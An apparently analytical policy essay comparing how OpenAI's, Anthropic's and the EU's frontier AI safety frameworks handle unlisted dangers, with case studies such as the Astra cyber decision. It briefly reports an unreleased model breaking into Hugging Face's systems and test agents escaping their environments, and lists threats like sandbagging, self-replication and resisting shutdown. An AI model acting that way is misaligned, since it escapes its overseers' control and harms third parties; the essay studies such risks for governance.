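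Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that was better at mathematics and coding than many leading models. They think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason before replying by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Such models depend heavily on inference compute, which the threshold did not count. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and the group may be more dangerous than any one of them.

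Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute will become harder to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate training data. The Commission answers both questions in its guidelines, but American states could each answer them differently. A harder case is a frontier model that discovers a better design for its successor, which then needs far less compute to train.

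They also oppose using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. This objection is serious for any catch-all that depends on a developer's own test results, but weaker against SB 1047's performance test. That test was based on what someone could reasonably expect of a model, so a developer could not have escaped it simply by not running the benchmarks.

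A company-based trigger can cover everything a large developer does, including its smaller models and how well it protects its algorithmic secrets. It could also cover some companies that have only light duties under California's revenue test. For example, a startup with $50 million in revenue could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not require the startup to have a safety framework, but it would be well over Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending line.

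Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* offers another reason to base thresholds on company size rather than compute. American banking law places stricter rules on larger banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason.

A spending trigger would also miss some companies, such as one that spent $200 million and matched the leaders through better algorithms or by distilling their models. Applying the trigger also takes some judgment, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers only work aimed at models whose adaptability or reasoning is comparable to that of humans. A large technology company might dispute which of its projects fit that description.

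Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a first filter for deciding which models to test. Without one, every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt startups most. Some other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release, which may be too late. The article calls a similar-capability clause like SB 1047's "a bit of a fudge", but says a fast-moving industry may sometimes need one.

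The choice between a compute trigger and a spending trigger depends partly on where dangerous capabilities will appear first. If they appear first at the richest companies, a spending trigger would cover those companies' small models as well as their large ones. If small companies then make cheap copies within months, neither trigger will cover those companies, and a legislature that wants to include them needs a separate power to add them.

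Congress has not settled the question either. According to Maldonado, a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition as the states, so it isn't a hybrid. Maldonado would prefer Congress to tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

A federal definition could also affect whether California covers capable models below the compute line. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027, with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted the draft's wording, the department would find it harder to recommend covering those models.

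## What do safety frameworks say about dangerous capabilities that are not on their lists?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it may not bind them to the frameworks with the most open-ended wording. OpenAI sets out its own policy on severe risks in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but uses a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate documents and treats its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. A regulator who wanted to enforce a catch-all clause from either company's own policy would presumably have to find a matching promise in that company's compliance documents.

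### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories of dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it must also have them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

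A danger becomes a Tracked Category if it meets five criteria. It must be:

- plausible, so that someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm;
- measurable, so that OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the danger;
- severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new, meaning that the same people could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
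- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

An interpreter can see from these criteria what the listed dangers have in common, which a phrase like "and similar risks" would not show. But a danger has to satisfy all five, and the measurability criterion is hard for a new danger to meet. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's 2025 framework, which had four similar criteria but no separate one for measurability.

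Suppose OpenAI's staff notice that a new model is very good at moving financial markets, and think someone could use it to cause a crash costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the danger met the other four criteria, it would stay off the tracked list if OpenAI couldn't build a test that closely tracks the ability. This requirement is practical, because a threshold that nobody can test for would never reliably trigger anything. But people are least able to measure a danger when they have just discovered it, which is also when a catch-all would be most useful.

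OpenAI has a second list for such cases, called Research Categories. It currently contains five:

- long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests from how the model performs in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
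- undermining the safeguards that people place on the model;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might happen, work on ways to measure it, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also names a "potential response" to each. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own, if the model already has High capabilities in a Tracked Category. For nuclear weapons, it is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. But no Research Category has a threshold that by itself stops a release. The market-crashing model could therefore go on sale before researchers had worked out how to test it, unless OpenAI's leaders chose to hold it back.

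OpenAI does not commit to putting a dangerous capability even on its research list. When it determines that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it" as either a tracked or a research category.

The criteria can also remove a danger from the list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 because the risks did not fit the new criteria, and now relies on usage rules, monitoring and work on wider social responses. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the capability.

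### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dealt with gaps more actively. It called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team had to watch for new dangers and make the case for adding them to the list. It sent a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, who could change how often it did so.

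The sample scorecard in that document had a row for unknown unknowns, with an example rating of "low". OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below in the categories it considered, so in principle a high score in this row might have stopped a release. But OpenAI defined the levels from low to critical only for the four named dangers, so readers could not tell what a "high" level of unknown risk would be.

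Version 2 has no such row. OpenAI relies on a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. The company promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and it can speed up a decision if a severe risk develops quickly. The newer text sets clearer criteria for adding a danger to the list but weakens the duty to look for new ones. The older duty was also easier to check, because an auditor could have asked for the monthly reports and seen whether the team had looked for anything new, without judging whether it should have found more.

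OpenAI has acknowledged that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework needs to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. It was still applying the framework's Critical threshold when it later published *Path to Astra*.

### Open about models, closed about dangers

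OpenAI tests a wider range of models. Its framework applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if existing safeguards documents don't already address the risks. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some systems that only its staff use, and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, which New York removed from its law. OpenAI sets no compute threshold here, so a model like the invented Birch, which matched the best models with less than 10^25 operations, would clearly be covered if OpenAI had built it.

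However, capability thresholds exist only for tracked dangers. A small model that was good at crashing markets and little else would have no threshold to reach, so it could fall outside the clause no matter how dangerous it was. The clause therefore prevents developers from using a model's small size to escape coverage, but it doesn't fill gaps in the list of dangers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. But OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the panel's members, makes all final decisions on releases and can act without the panel. A committee of OpenAI's board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations, but no outsider has a vote.

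OpenAI also uses judgment to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It first runs automated tests with preset scores called indicative thresholds. If a model scores below them, the panel may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it scores higher, the panel can accept that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

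Such judgment can widen or narrow the rule. An expert's worry could lead the panel to treat a model as dangerous despite a modest score, and a deep dive could persuade it to discount a high one. Version 2 doesn't specify how to decide if the evidence remains unclear. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, but it presents this as an example of caution, not a promise to do the same every time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took this approach to cyberattacks in August 2026.

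### Anthropic's minimum set

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. A model passes the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third concerns models that companies or governments rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth concerns models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI and weapons development.

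Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess and analyses threats that "at a minimum" include the four above. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives examples such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The market-crashing model could fit that description, and Anthropic could discuss it without having a finished test.

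However, adding a danger to its report creates few obligations for Anthropic. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, but the policy doesn't prescribe safeguards for dangers outside the four thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next. The officer's duties also include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

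How soon Anthropic must report a danger also depends partly on whether the danger is listed. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for the listed dangers. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. If its staff discovered a new kind of danger in a model it had already released, the policy would let Anthropic wait until its next regular report, which could be months away.

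Outsiders have some opportunity to object. Anthropic must arrange an external review when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees also receive the full report. Roughly once a year, a separate outside check covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The checker could confirm that Anthropic had published its criteria for choosing threats, but would not judge whether it had chosen the right threats.

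Anthropic also writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or release even in cases its specific commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) says it added this in April to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clause extends the policy to more cases but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, and any company is already free not to sell its product. The clause could still help an employee argue for a pause, since a manager could not reply that the policy rules one out.

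### From preset tests to an argued case

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was closer to a set of bright lines than the current one. It relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. It required testing every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said it did this mainly because preset tests might miss emerging risks or flag a model that wasn't close to the danger, and because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer as a fixed requirement, because nobody could yet predict the right buffer with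 confidence.

Anthropic's experience with the first version influenced this change. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. The delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety, but anyone who knew the test dates could have detected it, while recognizing a weak affirmative case requires expertise and access to the evidence.

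The change does make it harder, in one way, to meet the letter of the rule without serving its purpose. A developer that knows the exact test can adjust a model or the testing conditions to pass it, but a good score alone won't satisfy an honest reviewer if other evidence points to danger. This benefit depends on having such a reviewer, because a developer that judges its own argument has more freedom than it had under the preset test.

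In February 2026, Anthropic went further with version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its policy. Earlier versions had required specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

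Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has needed repeated revision, even though it includes a number. One way for a model to cross it is to help double the overall rate of progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation was a substantial cause.

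Version 3.4 clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold on this test if it only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to a threefold increase a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold, AI is responsible for a large part of the progress, but the rate hasn't doubled. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect a runaway acceleration, and reasons that a steady trend may just continue. A model could still cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised it twice since February.

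Google DeepMind keeps more closely to a list. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and defines the minimum capability a model would need for each. It mainly deals with new dangers by revising that list. That version added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, which is much the same danger. Whether a danger is listed therefore depends a good deal on which company wrote the list.

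### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Developers also worry about being alone in accepting a burdensome restriction. If one company stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI and Anthropic have different clauses for this situation.

Under OpenAI's clause, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

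Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous biology requests and that a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could perhaps relax its target to 90%, because people determined to get help could already use the rival's model, but it could not go down to 50%. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the overall risk would rise. How far it may relax its safeguards depends partly on the least careful company with a comparable model, which is the race to the bottom OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

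Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0. Its previous policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and won't commit to meeting the industry recommendations alone. For the most advanced models, those past its threshold for automated AI research, it makes two conditional promises to delay:

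- If it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.

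Neither promise requires Anthropic to wait in the wide range of cases between these two situations, including the one where competition is probably most dangerous. Suppose two competitors are about to develop such models, one with excellent safeguards and the other with poor ones. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one competitor is careless. Anthropic has also promised a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost or less, but not necessarily to delay for it.

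Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Other developers have written the comparison into different parts of their frameworks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt its own protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month built the comparison into the threshold, so that a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed attacks. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same, Meta would not need a separate exception to argue that its own model was below the threshold.

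### Four named risks and a duty to look for more

The EU's code of practice deals with unlisted dangers more directly than the companies' own policies. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other systemic risks.

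First, the provider lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. The provider then considers the nature and sources of each risk, including whether it comes from the model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, and identifies which risks are systemic. Throughout, it must consider information about similar models and past incidents, as well as relevant information from the AI Office and the EU's scientific panel.

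The market-crashing model would be hard to ignore under this process, because economic security is one of the suggested subjects. The provider could still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, but it would have to describe its process to the AI Office in a report on the model, and the office could ask why it had reached that conclusion. A scientist on the panel could also point out a danger the provider had missed or preferred not to investigate.

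A provider that identifies another systemic risk has much the same duties as for the four named ones. It must analyse the risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and go ahead with the model only if the risk is within that level. For the named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based largely on what the model can do, but for others it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable. If a new danger is hard to measure, the provider may therefore assess it differently but must still assess it, whereas under OpenAI's five criteria the same difficulty can keep the danger off the tracked list.

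The provider still makes the first judgment, and a company that wants to find no risks beyond the four listed has some room to do so. The Code is also voluntary. Its catch-all differs from the companies' own versions mainly because it requires a search for other risks and gives an outsider the results.

### How OpenAI answers the Code

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It covers only the four risks that the Code names. OpenAI says it looks for risks through structured processes and a "holistic risk assessment", which is nearly the same wording as in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have found no other risks that qualified, or the fuller version may include more. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't list the risks it considered and rejected.

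One clear effect of the Code is that the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list in 2025, but it could not apply its own criteria to leave out a danger on the EU's list.

OpenAI has so far set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. It has set none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time. But the Code asks for measurable tiers for every risk it names, so judging by its public summary, OpenAI hasn't yet done everything the Code requires. The AI Office can press OpenAI on this, which nobody outside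 the company could do when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, in line with California's law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would therefore fall under the Frontier Governance Framework but might not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

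OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader in another respect, because it doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in the law. The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models that California's law or the AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover. Both frameworks could therefore fail to cover a small model outside those laws that was unusually good at manipulating voters, because the Preparedness Framework leaves out that danger.

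The table compares what happens when a danger is on a list with what happens when it isn't.

| Text and danger | Trigger | Who decides | What must follow | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tracked danger | The model reaches a High or Critical threshold | The advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards before release, and at the Critical level during development too | For major releases, test results and the reasons for release |
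| The same framework, Research Category | OpenAI thinks the ability could contribute to severe harm, but it doesn't meet the five criteria | The same people | Research into the threat and how to measure it; no threshold that stops release | Summaries where feasible |
| Anthropic's policy, one of the four listed dangers | The model reaches the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The company's planned safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions |
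| The same policy, another catastrophic danger | Anthropic includes it under its own criteria | The same people | An analysis of the remaining risk, but no prescribed safeguards | Its criteria and analysis, in the Risk Report |
| EU Code, one of the four named risks | A signatory has a systemic-risk model | The provider, subject to checks by the AI Office | Measurable tiers, assessment and enough mitigation to make the risk acceptable | A summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the AI Office gets a fuller report |
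| EU Code, another systemic risk | The provider identifies it through the required search | The provider, subject to the same checks | The same duties, with other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk | The same |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | OpenAI, subject to checks by the AI Office | Mainly monitoring and other measures after release | A public summary of its approach |

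## What happened when developers had to apply their own judgment clauses?

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. No OpenAI model had ever been placed at that level, and the company had written that it would stop developing any model that did reach it until it had specified good enough safeguards.

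### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any by then, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model got that far. When it published its separate compliance framework in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach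 to the most serious risks.

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It gathered more evidence over the next few weeks. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark in which models turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent ones. According to OpenAI's post of 1 September, Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

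OpenAI then formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The evidence in its announcement comes largely from browsers and an operating system, so the company could have argued for a lower level by saying that these were not "many" critical systems.

OpenAI made this decision itself, and its leaders had the final say under the process in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In its posts in August and on 1 September, OpenAI didn't report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The security firm Irregular tested the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a White House official told Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, but neither Irregular nor the administration had a vote. Who was doing the work inside the company is also disputed. Constantin (2026),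 in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads and its largest planned training run were still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in a single post that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

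OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI held back only some of the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

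The Critical threshold doesn't explain all of the slowdown that summer. In July, during testing, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

### Did OpenAI follow its own instruction?

OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework. In August it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development when a model may be approaching that level, and OpenAI added them. By the time it made the formal finding, it had also described the safeguards it thought necessary, so it no longer had a reason to halt.

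The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI chose the date of the finding. A company could keep testing a model while it builds the safeguards, announce the finding and the safeguards together, and never halt. The instruction has force only if it applies while the company is still unsure. On that reading, OpenAI did not follow it, because some training and testing of Astra went on in August. OpenAI also does not appear to have published a Critical standard like the High one, which has an appendix of example safeguards and ways to test them.

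A complete halt might not have been safer. If the danger came from running Astra on poorly protected systems, pausing only the work on those systems dealt with it and let safety research on the model continue. OpenAI moved that research to the new systems first. But OpenAI also wrote the new controls, decided which work met them and judged when to resume. Checking the partial pause would have required access to its internal records, whereas anyone could have checked a complete halt.

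OpenAI had written that it "expected" to update its framework, which was not a promise, but it didn't do so. Its announcement of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it handles risk from training through deployment, but as of early December no new version of the framework appears to be public. The update was the obvious place to set the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI released its first Critical model without that update.

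OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may stop some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI set no figure in the framework for how many refusals are enough, so a critic who thinks 8.5% is too high can't show that the company broke its rule.

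*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin was less impressed, because OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI was cautious about Astra only weeks after it had badly misjudged another model.

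Axios contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own commitment to pause. Anthropic did so before it had to carry out the commitment, while OpenAI kept its instruction to halt but interpreted it narrowly.

### When the safeguards were ready

OpenAI had an easier decision to make about Astra's biology results. It compares a model's scores on four tests with thresholds set in advance to judge whether the model is at the High level, which concerns helping novices make known biological weapons. Astra passed two of the tests outright. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and this raised Astra's score on a third test from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative, but it still treated Astra as High as a precaution. It acknowledged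 that later laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below the Critical level for biology. In the same document that reported Astra's results, it replaced two of its three older tests for that level with three new ones. It admitted that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the two retired tests, which helps address the suspicion that changing tests while applying them invites. Astra scored 0% on one, where the threshold was 30%, and 11% on the other, where it was 90%.

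Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those with access to Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but decided that it could no longer rule this out.

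The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were in charge of such decisions. On 22 May Anthropic activated ASL-3, which included filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The company said that acting early simplified the release because it could keep studying the model with the safeguards already in place. The safeguards have since become permanent, and in the July 2026 version of its policy Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on them.

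Eight days before activating ASL-3, however, Anthropic had narrowed its security requirements. The safeguards already didn't have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and after the change they didn't have to stop other sophisticated insiders either. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it.

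Anthropic had published an outline of its ASL-3 plans in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. When it became unsure about Opus 4, it had safeguards ready to turn on, and a mistaken precaution would have led to little more than some wrongly blocked questions and extra security work. OpenAI had no such plan for the Critical level, and a full halt would have been far more disruptive. The two companies were about equally cautious in deciding that a threshold might apply, but they differed in how closely they followed the instruction attached to it, probably because following it would have been a much greater burden for OpenAI.

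### Asking sixteen colleagues

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that described the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because the model did too well on most of them. In the model's system card, the company said it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to be able to do so within three months, even with better tools. The other five at first thought it already could, or probably could with good enough tools. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became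 more pessimistic on reflection. It then counted none of the 16 as believing the model met the threshold.

Some of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile, so asking them again was reasonable. But if Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards the threshold, the follow-up could only move the result away from it. Some of the eleven may have misunderstood the question too. The respondents worked for the company that would have to carry out the extra duties, although they knew better than almost anyone what the model could do.

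Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic therefore tried to make less depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and on 10 February it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report examines the danger that a model might secretly work against the people using it. This is much of what the affirmative case would have covered, so if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, the mistake did less damage than it might have.

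Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current tests are whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of progress, a much higher bar than the old test based on an entry-level researcher. But sabotage now has its own threshold, which a model can cross even if it is far from being able to replace all of those researchers.

Readers soon noticed that "doubling" in the new wording could mean either twice as much progress in what AI can do or twice as much output from each researcher. Suppose a model doubled each researcher's output, but chip shortages limited the gain in AI progress to 30%. The model would cross the threshold under the second meaning but fall well short under the first. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, on 2 April, and said this did not significantly change the policy.

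Under the July clarification, merely keeping progress from slowing doesn't count, because Anthropic also requires progress to be twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

Both changes make the threshold harder to cross than the alternative reading would have, and both fit its purpose of detecting a runaway acceleration. But the company had an interest in the answer each time, and no outsider had to approve the new wording.

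### A model that no threshold covered

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available, although nothing in its Responsible Scaling Policy required this. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software and, according to Anthropic, had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic noted in the system card that its decision did not stem from the policy.

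Five days earlier, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause. The decision about Mythos Preview fits that wording, but the company could have made it without the clause. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, more than four years before it had a framework. Such restraint may depend more on a company's leaders and circumstances than on its written policy.

Anthropic restricted an entire model although no threshold required it to, while OpenAI released a model at its highest level to the general public and limited only the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. Anyone who had read only the two companies' policies would have predicted the opposite. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had five more months to improve its safeguards, and defenders had used some of that time to repair their systems.

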